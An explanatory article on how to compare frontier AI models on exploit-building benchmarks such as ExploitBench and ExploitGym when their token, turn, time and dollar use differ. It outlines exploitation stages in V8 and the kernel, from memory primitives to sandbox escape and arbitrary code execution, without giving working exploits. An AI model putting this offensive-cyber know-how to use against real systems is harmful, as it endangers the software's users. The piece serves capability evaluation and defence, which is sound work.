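# How to compare frontier AI models on cyber-exploitation benchmarks when their token use differs

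## What exploitation benchmarks test and what a run consumes

OpenAI claimed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) that its new model was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench benchmark while using only about a third of the output tokens. To interpret that claim, a reader needs to know what the benchmark measures and what a count of output tokens leaves out.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

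A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that someone could abuse. In a typical case, the program reserves memory for 100 characters but never checks the input's length, so a longer input overwrites memory used for something else. Often the only visible result is a crash. An exploit is an input, or a small program, that uses the mistake to do something the attacker should not be able to do, such as read another user's file. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, warns against conflating them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, a larger benchmark from the same period, both test exploitation, since the agent starts from a bug that somebody has already found and fixed.

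Most of the work lies between the crash and a useful exploit. An attacker builds and combines primitives, which are small, reliable capabilities such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. Modern software makes this harder by randomizing the addresses of code and data and by isolating some of the memory in a sandbox. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker runs code of their choice on the target. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares arbitrary code execution in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, to taking control of an entire browser tab.

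### ExploitBench: how far up the ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) builds its benchmark from 41 bugs in V8, a deliberately hard target that runs inside Edge and Node.js. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs against the version of V8 then in use.

For each bug, the agent gets a short description, the source code of the vulnerable version, ready-built copies of the program, a debugger, and the patch (the code change that fixed the bug). The patch helps the agent a lot because it shows which lines were wrong, and many patches include a test that already triggers the bug in a basic way. The agent does not get a finished example of an attack. It has six tools: one returns the instructions, one runs shell commands, three list, read and write files, and one submits an attempt for grading. The agent can submit any number of times,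 and it keeps credit for every capability it has shown.

There are 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 1 at the top.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the agent has shown | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | A special build records which lines ran |
| 4 | 3 | Its input triggers the bug | The grader runs the vulnerable and the fixed version and compares them |
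| 3 | 4 | Controlled reads, writes and similar primitives inside V8's sandbox | Random challenges inside the sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | Reads and writes anywhere in the process, and discovery of the shuffled addresses | Random challenges outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | Control over which instruction runs next, then arbitrary code execution | A random target address, then a random string that only the attacker's own code could set |

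Grading is automated, with no human or language model involved. For the upper three tiers, the grader draws fresh random values, runs the submission in three rounds with memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed. In the main runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address, and none earned credit for it.

An attempt ends after 300 turns, or as soon as the agent reaches arbitrary code execution. A turn is roughly one round of model output followed by one tool call, though the instructions encourage models to send several independent calls at once. Stopping at success affects token counts, because a model that succeeds at turn 110 stops using tokens there, while a model stuck on the same bug can continue to turn 300.

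This yields two kinds of score. Epoch AI describes the graded score on the public leaderboard as the average fraction of the 16 capabilities that a model reaches across repeated attempts. This score gives credit for partial progress, but it can hide large differences between models. With 40 bugs, for example, a model that reached only the eight easiest capabilities on every bug would average 0.5 without ever leaving the sandbox. A model that reached all 16 on 20 bugs and none on the rest would also average 0.5, but it would have 20 working exploits. The lowest capabilities also do little to distinguish models, since all nine that Lee and Brumley tested reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs.

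The other score counts the bugs on which a model reached a given tier. In the main condition, Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 of 41 bugs, and none of the eight publicly available models did so on any. These counts pool three attempts per bug, so a model that reached a crash in one attempt and a controlled read in another gets credit for both. The costs listed beside the counts are averages for a single attempt. For Mythos Preview that average was $203.93, so three attempts cost about $612 per bug.

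### ExploitGym: how many bugs end in a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a broad range of software. Of its 898 instances, 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives an input that already triggers the bug, a description, the source code and the built program, but by default no patch, which is nearly the reverse of what ExploitBench provides. It must turn that input into an attack on a separate running copy of the program.

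That copy holds a flag, a freshly generated secret that the agent cannot reach by legitimate means. An agent that submits the correct flag has shown that it ran code with privileges it should not have had. But old software has many flaws, and the agent may have exploited an easier one than the one it was given, so a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. Two judges were tested on 58 attempts that two of the benchmark's authors had labelled by hand. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 agreed with the labels on all 58, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

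Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the judge counted only 157 and 120 of these as successes. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore 16 by flags and 37 by successes. Wang and colleagues regard the off-target captures as a sign of capability too, which seems right, but the comparison is cleaner when both models attack the same bug.

The pass rate is the share of instances that end in success, so 157 successes out of 898 is 17.5% and 120 is 13.4%. Both figures come from one attempt per instance, with a two-hour limit. An agent that stalls one step short of success scores zero, just like one that gives up immediately. The highest possible pass rate is unknown, because the benchmark doesn't have a known working exploit for every instance and some of the bugs may not be exploitable.

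ExploitBench and ExploitGym both include V8 bugs, but a result on one does not apply to the other. ExploitBench keeps V8's sandbox and the other standard defences on, while the main ExploitGym results come from runs with them off. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the successful V8 instances with the defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 38 to 17 and GPT-5.5's from 27 to 3.

### One run, turn by turn

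In both benchmarks, the model works inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, passes results back and manages its memory of the task. The model itself only reads and writes text, in units called tokens. Each token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The following example uses an invented run with round numbers to show where the tokens come from.

On turn 1, the harness sends the model the instructions, the bug description and the patch, which total 5,000 tokens. The model generates 400 tokens of reasoning about what the patch changed and a 100-token tool call to search the source code for the affected function. The harness runs the search and gets 500 tokens of results. So far the model has processed 5,000 input tokens and generated 500 output tokens.

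Turn 2 needs those search results, and it also needs everything before them, because the model keeps no memory of its own between calls. The harness therefore sends the whole history again: the original 5,000 tokens, the 500 the model wrote and the 500 that came back. The model reads 6,000 tokens and writes another 500. On turn 3 it reads 7,000. (This assumes that the harness keeps the model's reasoning in the history.) If every turn adds the same amount, the run develops like this:

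| Turns so far | Output tokens | Input tokens | Input per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 19 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5,450,000 | 109 |
| 300 | 150,000 | 46,350,000 | 309 |

A run with an opening prompt of P tokens, g tokens added per turn, and T turns uses P × T + g × T(T − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also observes of agents that resend their history. Output grows only in proportion to the number of turns, so tripling the run from 100 turns to 300 triples the output and multiplies the input by 8.5.

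Real runs are less regular, because what a turn adds depends on what the agent does. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the cost of a single software-repair run turn by turn. The model's output was the largest cost in the first turn, when it planned, and in turns when it wrote scripts. Fresh input was the largest cost when it opened new files or ran tests. These costs came in spikes, while the cost of rereading the old history rose slowly. ExploitBench limits fresh input by cutting each tool result to 2,000 characters.

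The table's high ratio of input to output tokens is realistic for long tasks. *TraceLab* (2026) collects logs from developers using Claude Code and Codex. *TokTier* (2026) reports that these logs total 54.9 billion input tokens and 186.9 million output tokens, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. The logs come from ordinary programming sessions involving people, so exploit attempts may have a different ratio, but the same mechanism makes input exceed output in both.

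### Output, total and cached tokens

Output tokens are all the tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, even when the provider hides it. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same rate for hidden reasoning as for visible text. The output counts that Claude Code and Codex report already include hidden reasoning.

Total tokens are output tokens plus everything the model reads, including the same history again at every turn. In the invented run, 100 turns use 5.5 million total tokens, and less than 1% of them are output.

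Cached tokens are the part of the input that the provider has processed before. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse the earlier work and charge less for it. Most of an agent's input is of this kind. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, put the cached share at 94–98% of input in their own runs, and they write the cost of a run as

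cost = U + cC + pO

where U is the uncached input, C the cached input and O the output, all in tokens, while c and p are the prices of a cached input token and an output token relative to an uncached one. For GPT-5.6 Sol at launch, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with 90% off for cached reads, so c is 0.1 and p is 6. At those prices (leaving out a small surcharge for writing to the cache) 100 turns of the invented run cost about $4.70: $2.67 for 5.35 million cached tokens, $0.52 for 104,000 fresh ones and $1.50 for the output. Output is under 1% of the tokens and about a third of the bill. With no caching at all, the same run would cost $28.75.

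Caching changes the cost of a run but not the number of tokens it uses, a distinction *FlowPlan* (2026) also makes. Cache hits are easy to lose. Lee and Brumley got cache-hit rates of about 99% when they called the providers directly and zero when they used an intermediary service. Calling directly halved the cost per attempt and did not change the scores.

Output tokens alone do not determine the total either. For example, two agents might each generate 50,000 output tokens, but one thinks at length and acts rarely, taking 50 turns of 1,000 tokens, while the other takes 100 turns of 500. With the same opening prompt and 500-token tool results as before, the first reads about 2.1 million tokens and the second 5.45 million.

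### Effort, seeds and budgets

How much a model writes per turn depends partly on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it reasons before acting. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview ran at "max" effort, GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at "high". Changing the effort level can change both a model's score and its token use, so each result applies to a model at a particular effort level.

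Two attempts at the same task differ even when every setting is fixed. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair problems. The highest token count among the four runs was typically about twice the lowest, and up to thirty times the lowest in extreme cases. Evaluators therefore often repeat a task and call each repetition a seed. Lee and Brumley report three seeds per bug, OpenAI used five for its ExploitBench comparison, and ExploitGym has one attempt per instance.

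The budget limits a single attempt and can be set in turns, tokens, money or time. ExploitBench's runner limits turns. It records tokens and time but never stops an attempt because of them. Output per turn varied roughly threefold among the models Lee and Brumley tested. ExploitGym limits time. Within the same two hours, GPT-5.5 averaged 375 model calls per instance and Mythos Preview averaged 289, while Claude Opus 4.7, which often concluded early that a bug was not exploitable, averaged 54. Neither benchmark caps tokens, so a model's token use is a result of the run, as its score is.

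## Deciding what the comparison is for

The budget for a comparison should depend on the decision it serves. If two models score alike and one uses a third of the tokens, a company that pays for every run will clearly prefer that one, but the saving is almost irrelevant to a government that wants to know whether either model can take over a browser. Most decisions depend on one of three questions: the most a model can do when spending hardly matters, what each model does at equal spending, or what one working exploit costs.

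### Three questions and their budgets

A developer or government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release freely needs to know the most it can do. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The budget for that kind of decision should be generous, because a tight limit can only make a model look less capable than it is. For example, OpenAI tested its models on 20 recent V8 bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with ExploitBench's usual limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, so it ranks higher either way, but an official who relied on the 5.5% would have underestimated Sol's score by about half.

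Lee and Brumley also try to measure the most a model can do, so they pool three attempts per bug. Three may still be too few if a real attacker would make thirty.

A security team with a fixed budget wants the model that achieves more for that money, even if the other would do better with ten times as much. It therefore needs a matched-budget comparison. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) makes one from existing runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. It counts a puzzle as solved at a given budget only if the run cost no more than that budget.

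Without a comparison on a fixed budget, readers can easily mistake higher spending for higher skill. Serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI concluded it was unclear how much better the model was at finding bugs on a fixed budget.

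Cost per exploit is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. It helps determine which attackers could afford to use a model. Defenders who buy scans need a similar figure, the cost per confirmed bug. To compare models on this figure, each should run at the token limit that minimizes it, since a buyer would choose that limit.

In this invented example, two models each attempt the same 100 bugs once under each of three spending limits. Every attempt uses up its limit.

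| Limit per bug | Model A: exploits | Model A: cost per exploit | Model B: exploits | Model B: cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2 | $250 | 10 | $50 |
| $50 | 30 | $167 | 20 | $250 |
| $500 | 60 | $833 | 22 | $2,273 |

The $500 row matters for judging whether a model crosses a danger threshold, and Model A is far ahead there. Model A is also the better choice for a team with $5,000 to spend on all 100 bugs, as the $50 row shows, but Model B is better for a team with only $500, or $5 per bug. An attacker who needs one working exploit against any program would also choose B, because an exploit costs $50 with B and at least $167 with A.

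Within any row, both models spent the same amount, so the model with more exploits also has the lower cost per exploit. Cost per exploit therefore adds information only when each model can use its own best limit. B's low cost per exploit applies only to ten easy bugs. Raising its limit from $5 to $50 produces ten more exploits for another $4,500, or $450 each.

Rankings flip like this in real data as well. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports that Sol found 116 distinct bugs for about $4,300, or roughly $37 each. DeepSeek found only 19, but at $11 each. A vendor that wants its kernel as clean as possible would choose Sol, while someone with $200 to spend might well choose DeepSeek. (These are counts of bugs found, not exploited.)

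### The case for running a cheap model many times

*Why Mythos Doesn't Matter to Us*, by Hacktron, a company that sells AI security scans, argues that cheap models are more cost-effective even when they are worse on any single run. For example, it prefers a small model that finds a previously unknown vulnerability with 50% probability to a large one that finds it with 90% probability at ten times the price.

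The arithmetic is simple. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, four tries have a 93.8% chance of at least one success, which is higher than the large model's success rate, at 40% of the cost. Ten tries cost as much as one run of the large model and raise the chance to 99.9%. A buyer who can recognise a success and stop there would need about two tries on average, at a fifth of the cost of one large-model run.

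The idea predates the current security debate. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that repeated attempts by a DeepSeek model solved more software issues, at lower cost, than single attempts by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on programming-contest problems, the larger of the models it compared was almost always more cost-effective.

Hacktron's test used two login-bypass flaws in oauth2-proxy, a widely used program that controls access to web applications. Claude Opus 4.6 found one flaw in 7 of 7 runs and the other in 5 of 7, at about $79 a run. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found them in 9 of 10 and 10 of 10 runs, at about $3.70 a run. Hacktron treats the Gemini result as an outlier and suspects that it unintentionally tuned its prompts to that model.

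The rest of the argument depends on the formula. GPT-5.4 Nano found the first flaw once in ten runs, and Hacktron calculates that 20 runs would have an almost 90% chance of finding it at least once. But one success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of p, the success rate per run. The result is also compatible with a true rate of 2%, which would reduce the chance over 20 runs to 33%.

Hacktron limits its claim by saying that large models may be necessary for complex code such as browsers and kernels. ExploitBench and much of ExploitGym consist of such code.

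### Why ten tries rarely give 99.9%

The formula needs the success probability for one particular bug, but benchmarks report averages over many bugs. Huang (2026) shows in *The Retry Tax* how much this matters. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. The average is 50%, as in Hacktron's example, but a second try raises the share of solved tasks only to 59%. It would reach 75% if every task had a 50% chance. This is because nine in ten of the tasks still unsolved after one try are hard ones. Ten tries raise the share to about 83%. If the hard half had no chance of success, the share would never exceed 50%.

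So the 99.9% figure requires independent tries, and tries on one bug are not independent. In Huang's example, a task that has failed once has an 18% chance of success on the next try. All ten tries share the same model, prompt and bug, so whatever made one fail is likely to make the others fail. Runs of one model can also be very similar. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 attacks on the same test system, and GPT-4o-mini started with the same file-transfer service in 82% of its runs.

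Measured results fall well short of the formula. Huang reanalyses four recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 software-repair tasks. The agent completed 59.7% of the tasks with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, four would have completed 97%. The average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, and each task added by the fourth attempt cost about $10.

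The shortfall is similar on SRE-Bench, a benchmark for working out what a program does without its source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Sol at maximum effort solved 55.8% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas the formula would predict 96% within four. Astra at medium effort solved 72.2% in one attempt using 34,200 output tokens, compared with roughly 966,000 for Sol's four attempts.

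Some bugs remain unsolved even after repeated attempts. *HoF-Bench* (2026) ran ten models four times each on 95 real vulnerabilities, and the forty runs together found 84 of them. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), no model produced a crash on 13 of 77 challenges with confirmed bugs.

On ExploitBench, the eight public models still had not achieved arbitrary code execution after three further attempts per bug with coaching from the harness. This doesn't prove that the chance is zero, since a model with a 5% chance on a bug would usually fail six times in a row. Results on the lower tiers help show which models might benefit from more attempts. About 250 attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 cost as much as one by Mythos Preview, but Haiku never built even a tier 3 primitive, so there is little reason to expect an exploit even from 250 attempts. GPT-5.5 got as far as controlling which instruction ran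 next on one bug, and it completed that exploit when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own Codex harness, so more attempts could plausibly help it.

Repeated attempts clearly help when a model can solve a task but does so unreliably. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% and 49% of 79 hacking puzzles. Repeated attempts can also reverse a ranking. On *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed Astra by 6.6 points with one attempt but narrowly led with four, 73.6% to 72.8%.

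HoF-Bench provides the best evidence for the cheap-model strategy on a security task. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four passes by the strongest single model found 65 for $128. Much of the advantage seems to come from combining models that miss different bugs, which Hacktron's formula doesn't account for because it assumes repeated runs of one model.

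It also matters whether the expensive model gets retries. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model scored 84.0% on general command-line tasks with 32 attempts, while the larger GLM-5.2 scored 72.8% with one. When GLM-5.2 also had 32 attempts, it led by 8 points. The small model might be the better purchase, even though GLM-5.2 can reach a higher score.

### Who checks the outputs

The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell which of the ten tries succeeded. This is fairly easy for exploits, because an attacker can often run the exploit and see, but bug reports take work to check. Hacktron counts a flaw as found before its validation step, and Flash Lite produced about 264 reports per run. Hacktron says a customer could run Flash Lite 14 times for the price of one Gemini 3.1 Pro scan. Those runs would produce about 3,700 reports, including duplicates between runs.

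Extra runs may add more noise than bugs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by the security vendor Snyk, ran the same scans five times. Of the models' findings that matched Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs, so the later runs mostly found the same bugs again. Of the other findings, only 14% appeared in every run, and half appeared just once. Some of those may be real bugs, but someone has to check them to find out.

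Suppose a large model costs $100 a run and a small one $10, and checking the output of either takes $50 of an engineer's time. One large run then costs $150 and ten small runs cost $600. If the small model needs two runs on average to find a bug, a buyer who could stop at the first confirmed bug would spend an average of $120, but someone scanning for unknown bugs doesn't know when to stop. A fair comparison gives both models the same total budget, which has to cover retries and checking as well as the first run.

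### AISLE's small models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the founder of AISLE, a startup that finds and fixes vulnerabilities with AI, makes a related case for small models. He took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to cheap models. All eight that he tried spotted a memory bug in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concludes that defenders can run cheap models over everything and make up for lower intelligence per token with broader coverage.

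Skeptics of Mythos cited the post widely, according to *Are mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. But Fort's models saw the vulnerable function directly, often with hints, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a large codebase. Fort concedes that this makes his results an upper bound for a fully autonomous scan. He adds that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way before querying a model. That may be right, but then the comparison should include the resources used to narrow the search, which his test doesn't measure.

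A later check weakens the eight-out-of-eight result further. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed several of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Three models, including the $0.11 one, wrongly called it vulnerable every time. A model that gives the same answer for broken and repaired code hasn't shown that it can detect the bug, and running it again wouldn't help. Only one model got both versions right in every run.

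Harder bugs also separated the models more. On a subtle flaw in OpenBSD, one small model reconstructed the whole problem while another called the code robust. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a separate test by Vidoc Security in which Claude Opus 4.6 found that flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

Fort's later *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* goes further, claiming that AISLE's full system, using widely available models, matches Mythos at finding unknown vulnerabilities and that the maintainers of the affected software confirmed every finding. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but outside confirmation makes it better evidence than the tests on isolated code snippets. The claim is still about finding bugs. Fort's first post grants that frontier models may have a real lead in building exploits, which none of his small models had the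 tools to attempt.

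## Choosing the unit in which the budget is counted

Two models with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another, as ExploitGym's two-hour runs show. The table gives averages per instance, using the call counts, times and estimated costs that Wang and colleagues report. They give no cost for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Calls to the model | Minutes | Calls per minute | Cost |
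|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 444 | 104 | 4.3 | $25.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 375 | 70 | 5.4 | $34.55 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 289 | 102 | 2.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 286 | 67 | 4.3 | $21.76 |
| GLM-5.1 | 246 | 118 | 2.1 | $6.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 175 | 76 | 2.3 | $9.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54 | 14 | 3.8 | $3.40 |

GPT-5.4 made the most calls, GLM-5.1 took the most time, and GPT-5.5 cost the most. GLM-5.1 ran far longer than GPT-5.5 but cost less than a fifth as much. An evaluator who wants to give these models the same budget therefore has to choose a unit to count it in, such as calls, time or money.

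### Turns

A limit on turns gives every model the same number of chances to act and see the result. ExploitBench uses one, and Lee and Brumley defend it mainly by criticising the alternatives. They argue that under a limit in dollars, results depend on the provider's prices as well as the model's capability, and prices varied about tenfold among the models they tested. Under a limit in hours, they argue, results also depend on how fast the provider's servers are at the time. They cite ExploitGym, where the number of turns varied about eightfold between models that all had the same two hours.

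That eightfold figure overstates the effect of server speed. It compares GPT-5.4's 444 calls with Opus 4.7's 54, but Opus 4.7 used only 14 of its 120 minutes on average. Most of its runs ended long before the time limit, so slow servers can't explain its low count. Calls per minute are a better measure of server speed, though they also depend on how much a model writes per call and how long its tools take to run. This rate varies about 2.6-fold across models, which is still enough to matter. At these rates, GLM-5.1 would make about 250 calls in two full hours and GPT-5.5 about 645.

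Lee and Brumley also have evidence from their own runs, where turn counts varied less between models than times did. Five of their models took an average of 139 to 192 turns, and 60 to 119 minutes, to build a first tier 3 primitive. At the lowest tier, the averages ranged from 32 to 144 turns and from 3 minutes to nearly four hours. But some of this difference comes from the test's design. Runs were capped at 300 turns but had no comparable time limit, and the averages leave out runs that never reached the tier, so turn counts had little room to spread.

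The main objection to counting turns is that the amount of reasoning in a turn can vary greatly. Lee and Brumley call a turn the same unit of effort for every model, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that output per turn varied roughly threefold. A model might use 200 tokens to decide to open a file, or 20,000 to work out how the program will arrange its memory, and each counts as one turn. It can also write a script that runs twenty commands in one turn. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the post that announced Sol's general release in July, describes a feature that reduces round trips to the model by having it write a small program that calls tools, filters the results and chooses the next action.

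A turn limit therefore favours models that do more in each turn. Over 300 turns, a model that writes 500 tokens per turn generates 150,000 tokens, and one that writes 1,500 generates 450,000. Two models can thus differ threefold in tokens under the same turn limit, which is the ratio in OpenAI's claim about Sol and Mythos Preview.

The choice of unit affects scores only if the limit stops some runs. Lee and Brumley doubt that their 300-turn limit held back the public models much, because failed runs ended after widely varying numbers of turns instead of clustering at 300. The same limit can be too tight for stronger models or harder bugs, as it was for Sol on recent V8 bugs.

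A turn limit is, however, easier to reproduce than a limit on money or time. Another evaluator can apply the same 300-turn limit two years later, even though prices and server speeds will have changed.

### Output tokens

A count of output tokens reflects the amount of work a model did more closely than a count of turns, since it includes the reasoning inside each turn. It also doesn't depend on prices or server speed. OpenAI uses it to compare two of its models on ExploitBench, where Sol scored 73.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% at similar numbers of output tokens.

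However, output tokens are not a common unit across companies. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A function name is one token if the vocabulary contains the whole name, but otherwise it might take three or four. Companies build their own vocabularies and can change them from one model version to the next, so the same exploit code can produce different token counts.

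Suppose model B's tokenizer produces 25% more tokens than model A's for the same text. If A uses 150,000 output tokens and B uses 450,000, B's count is three times A's. With A's tokenizer, B's text would come to 360,000 tokens, or 2.4 times A's count. A tokenizer difference of this size could explain a 20% gap in token use, but only part of a threefold gap.

An evaluator can compare two tokenizers by running the same text through both and taking the ratio of the token counts. The text should come from exploit runs, which contain many memory addresses and compiler output, because a ratio measured on ordinary English may not apply to them. For hidden reasoning, the provider reports the number of tokens but withholds the text, so outsiders can't recount them. The evaluator has to assume that the ratio for visible text also holds for hidden text.

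Equal output limits also tend to favour large models, which do more computing for each token they generate. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the same family as Sol, costs $6 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra costs $50. A million output tokens from either model would use the same share of the limit, even though Astra's cost more than eight times as much.

The biggest omission from an output-token count is input. An agent that opens many files and writes a short comment on each will produce few output tokens, although it may read millions of input tokens. The Decoder reports that Sol matches Mythos Preview on ExploitBench at around 150,000 output tokens. At Sol's price, that output costs only $4.50, not counting input.

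The hypothetical run described earlier also generates 150,000 output tokens if it lasts 300 turns. It would cost about $29 at Sol's prices, including $23 for rereading cached history. Output would account for less than a sixth of the total. Real runs may be shorter, particularly successful ones, but using far fewer output tokens could still reduce the total cost only slightly.

### Total tokens

A limit on total tokens counts an agent's history again each time the agent rereads it, so it favours models that take few turns and keep their histories short. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, also sets its limits in tokens.

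Rewarding economical token use can be fair. In the software-repair runs that Bai and colleagues studied, the models that used fewer tokens viewed and edited fewer files. For some of the models that used more, about half of all file actions returned to a file they had already viewed or edited. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on problems that all of them solved as on problems that none of them solved, so the gap doesn't seem to come from some models attempting harder work. A count of output tokens would miss most of this rereading.

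Counting total tokens gives every token the same weight even though cached input and output tokens have very different prices, so two runs with the same total can differ greatly in cost. At Sol's prices, ten million cached input tokens cost $5 and ten million output tokens cost $300.

Total tokens grow faster than the number of turns. The invented run uses 46.5 million tokens over 300 turns, but it would reach about turn 210 with half as many. So if one model used twice as many total tokens as another, it didn't necessarily do twice as much work. The total can also fall sharply, with no change to the model, if the harness summarizes or cuts old history.

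### Money

A dollar limit allows the same maximum spending on each model. Dollars are the natural unit for a buyer, and different kinds of token can be added together by counting each at its price. A dollar limit favours models with low prices, whether those come from efficient technology or from a provider's decision to charge less.

Counting the budget in money also shows how much a saving in output tokens is worth. This example uses Sol's prices from July 2026, including the 90% discount on cached input.

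| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Cost with a third of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 million | $30.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 |
| Fresh input | 3 million | $5.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Cached input | 27 million | $0.50 | $13.50 | $13.50 |
| Total | 31 million | | $58.50 | $38.50 |

Cutting output by 67% cuts the bill by only 34%, because the input costs the same as before. OpenAI also charges 25% extra for input that it writes to the cache. If all three million fresh tokens go into the cache, the original run costs $62.25 and the saving falls to 32%.

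The saving could be much larger. The example assumes that the model writes less per turn but takes as many turns. If it instead takes a third as many turns, fresh input also falls to about a third and cached input to about a ninth. The run would cost roughly $16.50, a saving of 72%. A buyer can't tell from the output tokens alone where in this range the real saving lies.

A newer model can use fewer tokens and still cost more. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens and Sol's costs $30, so Astra must use less than 60% as many output tokens as Sol to cost less on output.

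Astra's input is also more expensive, at $10 per million tokens. Suppose it reads the same input as Sol in the example and gets the same 90% discount on cached input. Its input alone would cost $57, leaving $1.50, enough for 30,000 output tokens, before it exceeded Sol's total of $58.50. If Astra reduced every kind of token by the same proportion, it would have to use less than about 55% of Sol's tokens to be cheaper overall.

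Comparisons in dollars can quickly go out of date because providers can change their prices at any time. A model that lost a comparison at equal cost in July might win it in October without having changed. A comparison in dollars should therefore include token counts, so that readers can recalculate it at current prices. Published costs can also be estimates. OpenAI calculated the costs in its July post by simulating runs offline, based on how its models behave in production, and it warns that real results may differ substantially.

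### Equal dollar limits in APEX-Accounting

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested models under equal dollar budgets. They chose dollars because models differ in their prices and in how they divide text into tokens. Their benchmark contains 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records, and scores each answer by the share of grading criteria it meets. Five models attempted the tasks with limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task.

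The harness enforced each limit by converting it into tokens:

millions of tokens = B / (0.9p + 0.1c)

where B is the budget in dollars, and p and c are the prices of a million input and output tokens. The formula assumes that 90% of the tokens are input. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which costs $10 for input and $50 for output, a dollar buys 1 / (9 + 5) = 0.0714 million tokens, or about 71,400.

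| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain in score from $1 to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | 43.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | 12.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | 9.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | 2.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | 4.7 points |

The ranking depended heavily on the spending limit. At $1, Meta's Muse Spark led with 47.2%, while Fable scored 11.8% and got zero on 38.8% of the tasks. At $50, Fable led with 55.2%, and Muse Spark was less than four points behind. Fable's runs cost an average of $32.36 at that limit, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark's.

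The same results show almost no gap between the models at similar token allowances. Muse Spark scored 47.2% with a $1 limit, which allowed it about 645,000 tokens, and Fable scored about 48.5% with a $10 limit, which allowed it about 714,000. When both had a $1 budget, Muse Spark was 35 points ahead. That lead matters to a company choosing a bookkeeping agent, but it is little evidence of which model is better at accounting because it mostly reflects Fable's price.

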